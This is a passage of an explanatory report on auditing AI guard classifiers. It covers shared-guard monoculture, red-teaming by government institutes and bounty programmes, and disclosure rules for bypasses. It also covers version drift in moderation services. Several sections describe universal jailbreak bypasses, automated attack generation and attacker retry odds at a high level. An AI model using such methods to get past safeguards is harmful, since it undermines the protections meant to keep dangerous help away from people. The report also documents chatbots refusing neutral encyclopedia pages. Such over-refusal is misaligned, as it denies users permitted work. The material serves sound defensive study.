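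The headline figure is also doubtful. The paper describes its scores as macro averages, which give safe and unsafe content equal weight, but its detailed table gives a macro F1 of 0.776 for prompts. The same table shows that GGuard caught only 46% of harmful answers. Where the source datasets conflicted or a case was very ambiguous, the authors let OpenAI's service and Llama Guard vote on the correct label. Both were also being tested against those labels, which, if anything, favoured GGuard's rivals.

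Machlovi and colleagues deserve credit for publishing an unfavorable result about their own guard model. Its false positive rate was 45 to 49 percentage points higher for content about Black or Muslim people than for content about non-binary people, the reference group. Customers could not detect this difference from an F1 score.

Kang and colleagues may also have had an interest in the results, because one of the lead authors is affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company. They tested 19 guards, including commercial services, and found that guards tend to let violations through more often than they block acceptable content. Language models generated the test examples, so the finding may not hold for what people write.

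Many of these benchmarks reuse the same data. BeaverTails, a collection of labelled chatbot conversations, appears in Liu's study, the Domyn comparison and GuardEval. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) also uses it, in a benchmark of 32,460 samples drawn from nine datasets. Unlike the others, that project relabelled its sources under one set of 15 categories, using several language models and human adjudicators. Without such checks, a labelling mistake in BeaverTails can affect several rankings at once, so agreement between the rankings is weaker evidence than it seems.

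### When many products share one guard

When a guard model is free and ranks well, many deployers have reason to choose it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. One cause, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations can afford to build their own system.

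If five services each wrongly block 2% of people and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five block the same person is 0.02 to the fifth power, or about three in a billion. If all five use the same guard with the same settings, the chance is 2%. Among a million people, both arrangements produce 100,000 wrongful blocks. With independent guards, those blocks fall on about 96,000 people, almost all of whom can still use at least one of the other services, while a shared guard blocks 20,000 people from all five.

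Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turn this into a measure:

homogenisation = share of people whom every service fails / product of the services' failure rates

If mistakes were independent, the value would be 1. The researchers found that systems trained on shared data reliably failed the same people more often. Using the same base model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Guard developers share both training data and base models, so buying from a different company doesn't guarantee different mistakes.

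The agreement that Stranisci's team measured gives a rough idea of where real guards fall between the two extremes. If two services have the same error rate *e*, and κ describes how far their errors coincide, then

share of people both block = *e*² + κ*e*(1 − *e*)

| Two services that each wrongly block 2% | Blocked by both | Chance that the second blocks someone the first blocked | Homogenisation |
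|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.04% | 2% | 1 |
| κ = 0.30 (as for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard) | 0.63% | 31% | 16 |
| κ = 0.60 (as for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard) | 1.2% | 61% | 30 |
| Same guard | 2% | 100% | 50 |

On these assumptions, someone whom one guard wrongly blocks has a 39 to 69% chance of getting past another, much lower than the 98% expected if the guards' mistakes were independent. The estimate is crude because the kappas cover all verdicts, including correct ones, so two excellent guards would agree almost completely while sharing hardly any mistakes. Measuring shared mistakes directly requires labels. Stranisci's team could try this by counting how many of its 500 annotated sentences the students would keep but all three guards flagged. At least one sentence qualifies, a partisan complaint about immigration and the Democratic Party's voter drive.

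Critics of monoculture usually worry about hiring, where one shared algorithm could shut a person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms employers use. A candidate whom the first employer narrowly rejects may be the second employer's top choice. They concede the argument fails if every employer hires anyone who scores above a fixed threshold, but they consider this unrealistic because the number of jobs would then depend on the algorithms.

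It is realistic for guards, because a guard allows everything below its threshold and there is no limit on how many messages it can allow. The objection that Hedden and Raghavan reject for hiring is therefore a good one for guards. Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result applies less well. They showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each user, but their model concerns employers choosing among the same candidates, and services don't usually compete to allow a message.

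Variety among guards also helps people who make harmful requests. If five guards each miss 5% of harmful requests independently, about 23% of those requests will get past at least one of them. For the most dangerous requests, where one success anywhere could be disastrous, a single very good guard may be safer than five different ones. For insults, slang or sexual content, giving wrongly blocked users somewhere else to go seems more important.

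Another advantage of sharing one algorithm, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that bias may be easier to find and remove. Bias in an open-weight guard is easier to find because a single audit applies to every product that runs the same release with the same settings. Removing it is harder because the provider can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so each deployer has to install the corrected version. IBM Research counted nearly 36,000 downloads of its three leading guards, but the count doesn't show which products use them, so an auditor who finds a fault may have no way to tell the people it affects.

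## Adversarial testing by outside experts

In adversarial testing, skilled people try to get past a classifier, hoping to find its weaknesses before people who want prohibited answers do. Those people can reword a refused request, try again and keep using whatever works. If many products share one classifier, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. The main result of the testing is how much effort the testers needed, which can't be learned from a benchmark's average error rate on a fixed list of examples.

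### Why averages mislead

Suppose that each new wording of a harmful request has an independent chance *m* of getting past a guard. Then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

If the guard catches 95% of harmful requests, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting one through by the fourteenth attempt. Attackers also learn from each refusal, which should improve their odds. Companies therefore look for and ban accounts that trigger many flags.

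According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges. The company's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the high-risk cyber examples in a deliberately difficult test set, and 94.8% of the biology ones. At the cyber rate, an attacker who needed to get ten answers past the monitor and could retry each one would make about 52 attempts, and the monitor would flag about 42 of them.

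A universal bypass is a single method that gets many different prohibited requests past a safeguard. An attacker with one could get all ten answers while triggering few or no flags. OpenAI thinks some universal bypasses probably exist for any model, so it tries to make them take a lot of time and resources to find.

Measuring how much effort it takes to evade safeguards can also help a developer estimate overall risk. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that uses this measurement to estimate how much its safeguards reduce the danger.

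### Who does the testing

What testers can find depends heavily on what the company lets them use.

| Testers | What they work with | Who learns the results |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Unreleased classifiers, unprotected models and internal policies | The company and some government agencies, with selected results for the public |
| Invited specialists | Whatever early access the company agrees to | The company first, which decides what to fix and when |
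| Bounty participants | The product the company names | The company, which often has to consent before anyone publishes |
| Academics and other outsiders | Open-weight guards in full, commercial products only as customers | Everyone, if the researchers publish |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded government tester. It has about 100 employees and £360 million of public money, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year. AISI has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they train their models. It publishes some of its research but keeps a lot private.

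FAR.AI, a non-profit, is one of the invited specialists. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a researcher who has found universal bypasses, wrote about the experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetable for fixes and don't guarantee they will act.

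### Inside access at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described what they had given the two government institutes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of tests on its Constitutional Classifiers, the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes received several early versions of the classifiers before release and continued to test later ones.

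The testers also received models with several levels of protection, from none to full. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. The unprotected model also helped them judge how harmful an answer was. Anthropic gave them descriptions of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests. Testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew when an attack was getting closer to succeeding even if the classifier still blocked it.

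The testers found weaknesses before and after release, including several universal bypasses. Anthropic fixed some weaknesses individually. In response to one universal bypass, it restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The institutes also built a system that improves attacks automatically, and used it to turn a weak universal bypass into an effective one.

AISI's work with OpenAI began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off some protections so that testers could examine one part of the system at a time, and it stopped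 banning their accounts.

The teams met roughly once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies. OpenAI also gave some classifiers further training. Several faults were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Running a labelled test set through the classifier would not have revealed these faults, just as it would not have revealed Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic.

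According to OpenAI, AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal bypass took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one. This is plausible, but the test couldn't confirm it because bans were turned off. An attacker with a supply of new accounts might have lasted longer.

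CAISI tested a different part of OpenAI's defences and in July 2025 found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for the user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought ChatGPT Agent's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then found an attack that bypassed those protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

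This help makes it harder to infer real-world risk from the institutes' results. A tester who can read scores and internal policies should find a bypass faster than an outsider, so the hours testers record probably overstate the danger from any one outsider. The combined danger may still be large, because a popular product has many outsiders.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a universal bypass for every system they tested. The bypassed models gave answers nearly as accurate as those of similar models with no safeguards.

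The effort needed to get past safeguards had risen sharply, at least for the best-defended systems. AISI tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons. An expert got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

The 40-fold ratio compares only two models, which AISI doesn't name, and it depends partly on what happened to be public when AISI tested the first. The expert used a publicly known weakness on that model, and the 10 minutes don't include the time somebody else had spent discovering it. The second model took seven hours because the expert had to develop a new bypass. The company behind it had evidently blocked the easy attacks, which is real progress. But seven hours is still less than a full day's work for one expert, although AISI expects that a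 novice would take far longer.

Protection also varied widely between companies and between types of harm. Some recent systems were broken with basic, widely available methods. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Xander Davies leads the AISI team that ran these tests. More capable models were not reliably safer. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

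Newer results suggest that strong protection has spread beyond biology. In May 2026, The Star reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. That is much closer to the 2025 figures for biology than to 10 minutes, though the tests may have used different standards of success.

Claude Fable 5 seems to have done better still. Anthropic told Insurance Journal (2026) that participants in an outside bounty programme had spent over 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal bypass. If testers found such bypasses at a steady average rate, 1,000 hours without one would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about one every 330 hours. Ten people working full-time would put in 330 hours in just over four days. This is good evidence that Fable 5 is harder to bypass than the seven-hour model, provided the bounty's participants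 were about as skilled as AISI's testers and had comparable access.

In February 2026 UK AISI reported an automated attack that produces universal bypasses of the best-defended systems. Hours of expert time are a poor measure of effort if a computer does most of the searching, so a useful report would also give the computing cost, the number of attempts and the number of flags they triggered.

Counts of weaknesses are even less informative. UK AISI says its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, and that a separate exercise on AI agents, run with the security company Gray Swan, found 62,000. These totals depend on how many people took part and what the organisers counted as a separate vulnerability, so they don't measure the relative security of agents and chatbots.

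### Old prompts and new ones

Academics can attack open-weight guards without permission. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the most accurate guard on public prompts, at 91.0%, but it scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Young takes this as a sign that benchmark scores are misleading, perhaps because some guards had been trained on the public prompts.

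The comparison is skewed for some guards because about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. A guard that allows nearly everything will look much more accurate on the public set even if it is equally bad at detecting harm in both. The two columns on harmful prompts below, calculated from Young's totals, remove this effect. They give a range for the new prompts because Young doesn't report how each guard handled the ten harmless ones. All figures are percentages.

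| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new | Harmless allowed, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | about 90 | 29–36 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | about 84 | 37–44 | 91.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | about 82 | 43–50 | 88.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | about 50 | 46–53 | 65.7 |
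| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | about 22 | 19–27 | 97.3 |

The three guards with the best public scores caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. But Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, and its reported 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts.

Training on the public prompts would explain the fall for the top three, but as Young acknowledges, so would the new prompts being harder. It is also debatable whether some of the new prompts are harmful. One prompt classed as harmful asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), which many deployers would want a guard to allow.

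Young also found that two guards sometimes answered the harmful request themselves instead of classifying it, a failure that an error rate doesn't show. NVIDIA's Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. A product that keeps only the verdict would be safe from this, but one that logs or displays the guard's full output might not be.

### When a bypass shut down a model

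A universal bypass for weapons advice is serious, but many other bypasses are minor. In June 2026, a dispute over whether a bypass was serious or minor took Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government responded to their report with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

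Anthropic argued in its defence that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models.

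Fable 5's cyber classifiers have a wide safety margin, as its biology classifier did at launch, and this probably contributed to the dispute. A person can bypass them and still obtain only what a less cautious company would have allowed. The more the classifiers over-block, the more such bypasses exist.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's draft rates a cyber bypass from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines four factors:

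- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, whatever its other ratings. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the Amazon finding would probably score 0. The scale is a sensible response to the confusion in June, but its most important factor requires someone to judge what rival models can do. The developer has an interest in concluding that rival models can do the same.

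### Reporting a bypass

In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately, gives the company a few months to fix it and then publishes. In September 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. Professional Security reports that they proposed bounty and disclosure programmes, drawing partly on AISI's experience of judging Gray Swan's competition.

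According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that companies define clearly what counts as a success, fix known weaknesses before inviting the public, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public the programmes should be.

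Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

Among developers of the most advanced models, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting bypasses, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bounty programmes for bypasses involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company grades each report against criteria that the participant can't see. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications, and Anthropic's forbids participants from disclosing even fixed weaknesses without the company's consent.

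Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working bypass before the company has fixed it could help someone build a weapon. Secrecy is harder to justify after the fix. A permanent ban on disclosure also makes it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber bypasses of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the greater openness to pressure on Anthropic in June, and they want the company to open a similar channel for weapons bypasses.

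People who test without an invitation can lose their accounts, because trying to get prohibited answers breaks the companies' usage policies, and they may also worry about legal action. Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith and follow set rules. But companies frequently exclude safeguard bypasses from their security programmes, which makes it unclear whether the promise covers them. A useful safe harbour for AI testers would have to name bypasses explicitly, rule out lawsuits and protect accounts, because a banned researcher can't finish the test or check the fix.

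Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack and no promise of a reply. They also dispute Google's reasoning, since some defences can block a whole class of bypasses when given a few examples. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal bypass that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

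Companies may also have a legal reason to stay silent, because a written record of a known danger could help someone sue them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive and grade reports, alert every affected company and set a deadline before publication. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the US, has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process, but the tool still depends on companies choosing to respond.

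Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments, so he has a professional interest in how this system develops. But the terms he and Barton-Cooper quote are the companies' own.

### Testing by permission

AISI's testers are more independent than most. The government pays their salaries, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. AISI has also published a finding unfavorable to AI companies, that every system it tested had a universal bypass.

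But AISI has no legal power to demand access, so it can test prototypes and read internal policies only for as long as the companies agree. That gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing any one of them. Its Trends Report doesn't identify the models behind the 10-minute and seven-hour results, though a deployer choosing between providers would want to know. Before that report, AISI had shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies, according to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

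Much of what the public knows about the 2025 collaborations comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that its purpose is to inform governments and help developers, and refers readers to Anthropic's and OpenAI's posts for the details. The same is true of CAISI's tests of Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but does not say how many hours they spent testing, how often their attacks succeeded or what the test conditions were. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. This would give CAISI more to test, but would not oblige anyone to publish the results.

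UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether all this is enough. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. AISI also sees value in showing the final justification to outsiders and publishing a redacted version. A company that followed these steps would give readers a specific claim to check, which they don't get from praise based on an unpublished test.

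### The missing false positive rate

None of the five steps, as AISI summarises them, involves measuring how many acceptable requests the safeguards block. The number of hours needed to find a bypass doesn't measure this either, because a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect result.

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the Amazon bypass in over 99% of cases, but it doesn't say how many more routine coding and debugging requests the classifier flags. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the fix was worth the extra flags, particularly if the bypass was as harmless as Anthropic maintains.

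OpenAI reports how often GPT-5.6's main model refuses harmless requests, but for the separate monitor it gives recall and no false positive rate. The largest version, Sol, avoided needless refusals on 98.9% of harmless biology prompts, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, while its share of safe responses to the most dangerous prompts fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra claims greater resistance to bypasses and fewer unnecessary refusals but gives no rates for either.

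Young's study measured both kinds of error, but it tried each prompt only once, so it couldn't measure how hard a persistent attacker would have to work. Government testers already receive early versions of the classifiers and can see the scores. They could run a labelled sample of acceptable requests through each version they attack, then publish the share it blocks alongside the hours they needed to get past it. If they repeated this after every fix, they would also learn how many more acceptable requests are blocked each time security improves.

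## Repeated measurement and changes between versions

An audit describes a classifier as it was when tested. Providers keep retraining their classifiers, adjusting thresholds and patching bypasses, often without changing the product's name. A deployer relying on last year's audit may therefore be using a version that nobody outside the provider has tested.

Drift is any change over time in the decisions that a named classifier returns for the same inputs. Auditors can detect it by resending those inputs. If the service returns scores as well as decisions, the pattern of changes also gives some clues about the cause.

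| What happens at the provider | What a repeated test would probably show |
|---|---|
| Staff retrain the classifier | Many scores shift, some up and some down |
| Staff move the threshold | Scores stay the same, but verdicts change for items between the old and new thresholds |
| Staff rewrite the policy | Scores shift mainly on topics that the new rules treat differently |
| Something goes wrong in running the service | Scores change suddenly, then return to their old values after the repair |
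| Staff put a different model behind the same name | Scores shift on most topics, and the categories may change too |

Some drift is accidental. In 2016 Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, retrained the classifiers that help editors find damaging edits. Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES & notes* (2016) explains that the engineers used the same training data, but random steps in the learning process still changed the scores. In the post's example, the estimated chance that one edit was damaging fell from 29% to 18%. A tool that flagged everything above 20% would have flagged that edit only before the update.

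### Perspective's changing scores

Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times used it to moderate comments. *Bye Bye Perspective API*, which David Hartmann and nine co-authors first posted in April 2026, surveys 241 papers that use or study the service. In 61 of them, researchers used Perspective to evaluate language models, and in 29 they used it to filter training data. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without offering pinned versions or a changelog. It ran an announcement group, but warned members that it couldn't tell them about every update.

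Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scoring had changed by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had used Perspective in 2020 to pick 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scoring range. In February 2023, Perspective rated the same sentences much less toxic.

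| Perspective score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

The first half of each sentence in the collection also serves as a prompt for language models. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a 49% drop, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

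The text was identical, so the classifier must have changed. Nobody had labelled the sentences by hand, so the scores can't show whether it had improved. Jigsaw may have fixed a lot of over-blocking, or the new version may have missed more abuse. Either way, a website that set its threshold in 2020 and left it alone could have been blocking far fewer comments by 2023 without anyone there deciding to.

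The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, adds new language models over time and keeps the results of the old ones, so Perspective had scored different models on different dates. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved answers of all 37 models. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, and 24 changed rank. An OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its answers were the same.

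Research on reducing toxicity had a similar problem. One technique, UDDIA, had a published toxicity score of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when Pozzobon's team rescored its output a few months later. The competitors' scores in the original comparison came from a 2021 paper. When the team rescored everything together, UDDIA did worse against its competitors than in the published results. Some of its apparent advantage probably came from a more lenient version of Perspective.

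Retraining doesn't necessarily remove a known bias. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) repeated a 2017 test of short sentences that name the speaker's identity, such as "I am a man", and got much the same scores. In the 2024 audit of five commercial services, words for LGBTQIA+ people still raised Perspective's scores.

### What closes with Perspective

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Discourse, which makes software for online forums, has an official plugin for Perspective. Forums that use it will need a new classifier and a new threshold, because a score of 0.7 from one service doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another.

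Auditors will no longer be able to test Perspective on new text. Hartmann's group has archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers can still check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective on those texts. But the archive can't recover scores from earlier versions or show how Perspective would have scored a new sentence, such as one with "gay" swapped for "straight". The group has asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave annotators.

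The group argues more broadly that researchers should own and govern the tools they measure with. It sets out ten requirements for a successor, starting with a pinned version that researchers can cite. It criticises OpenAI's moderation service for offering a single name, omni-moderation-latest, behind which the model may change. That criticism is too harsh, because OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* names a dated release, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. Developers who use the "latest" name do run the risk the group describes. OpenAI says in its moderation guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that thresholds based on the model's scores may need recalibrating.

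Perspective's users had conflicting needs. A researcher comparing online abuse in 2019 and 2023 needs a classifier that stays the same, while a newspaper moderating comments needs one that keeps up with new slurs. Jigsaw could have served both by keeping old versions available, at some expense. Retraining the classifier was reasonable, but researchers needed to know when it happened.

### A fault that lasted less than a day

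OpenAI's moderation service began returning incorrect scores at around 3 p.m. on 19 September 2023, according to OpenAI's *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023). The problem also affected ChatGPT. Engineers fixed it the next morning by restoring an earlier version, which suggests that a faulty update caused the problem. The notice doesn't state the cause, the number of wrong decisions or whether the service was blocking too much or too little.

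The fault lasted about 20 hours. An auditor testing once a week at a random time would have had a 12% chance of catching it. A deployer could have caught it by sending a few dozen test messages every hour, and would then have needed dated logs to find which decisions to review.

### AI Watchman and the summer of 2025

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that automatically repeats the same tests and publishes the results. It covers 421 topics, 401 of them from the Pew Research Center (an American polling organisation) and 20 from research on censorship in China. The researchers saved fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics so that later edits couldn't affect the results. They chose Wikipedia because its tone is neutral, so any refusal is probably a reaction to the subject.

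AI Watchman sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation service every week. About every two weeks it also asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and records a refusal if the response contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat". DeepSeek gets the pages in both English and Chinese.

The moderation service's results hardly changed between late June and early September 2025. In every complete run, it flagged 89 or 90 of the 3,774 items (a page counts once for each topic it belongs to). OpenAI's older moderation model had flagged only 12 of the same items. OpenAI had announced the new model as more accurate, but a deployer that moderates encyclopedia-like text would have seen flags increase more than sevenfold after switching to it.

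Most of the new model's flags were for violence. One was for a biographical page describing the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. That flag may be correct, because OpenAI's violence category includes any content that depicts death or injury. A history website would still be unwise to block everything the model flags.

Dai and colleagues report unannounced changes in chatbots' refusals, which may come from the main model rather than a separate gatekeeper. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September, during negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing abortion pills.

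These percentages come from only about ten pages per topic, and the 20% for abortion was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The run on 18 August covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 items, so the starting figure for Israel may be unreliable. AI Watchman also follows 52 categories on several models, so a few would probably jump by chance in any fortnight.

The researchers looked further into the abortion result by sending some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

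| Wikipedia page | Result in earlier runs | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (the control) | Not refused | 0 |

The repeated tests show that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages consistently by then. They are weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times before September. If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75% of the time, a single earlier test would still have had a one in four chance of recording no refusal. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, which seems reasonable. Only the timing supports a link to Texas, which they acknowledge is speculation.

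Running the chatbot tests weekly would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year. Repeating every question 100 times would raise that to more than $1 million. Monitoring a gatekeeper can be much cheaper. OpenAI's moderation service is free, and its counts were so stable that a single run each time was probably enough.

### An audit that no longer fits its model

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how well an audit holds up after a year. The study tested language models making investment decisions, not gatekeeper models. Each model read a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's gender, origin and university. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers.

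Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run of the main pitch. Of the four models tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Its average preference for elite founders had shrunk from €16,950 to €12,966. Across all nine measured effects together, the difference between the two years would arise by chance about once in 200 times if nothing had changed. This is decent evidence that GPT-4.1's decisions changed, but none of the nine effects passed the strictest test individually, so there is not much evidence about which biases grew or shrank.

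A repeated audit can mislead if it rechecks only one measure of bias. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, when it funded them, gave them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by more than two thirds.

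Facchini separates two kinds of drift. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example with new infrastructure, default settings or safety filters. In product drift, the provider retires the model or replaces it. On 8 October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and recorded the switch in its changelog. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of drift they are seeing, and Facchini can't rule out that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4.1 while keeping its dated name.

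Providers also decide how much warning customers get before a model disappears.

| Company | Notice it promises for established models | Notice it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement in the study |
| Google | None stated | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

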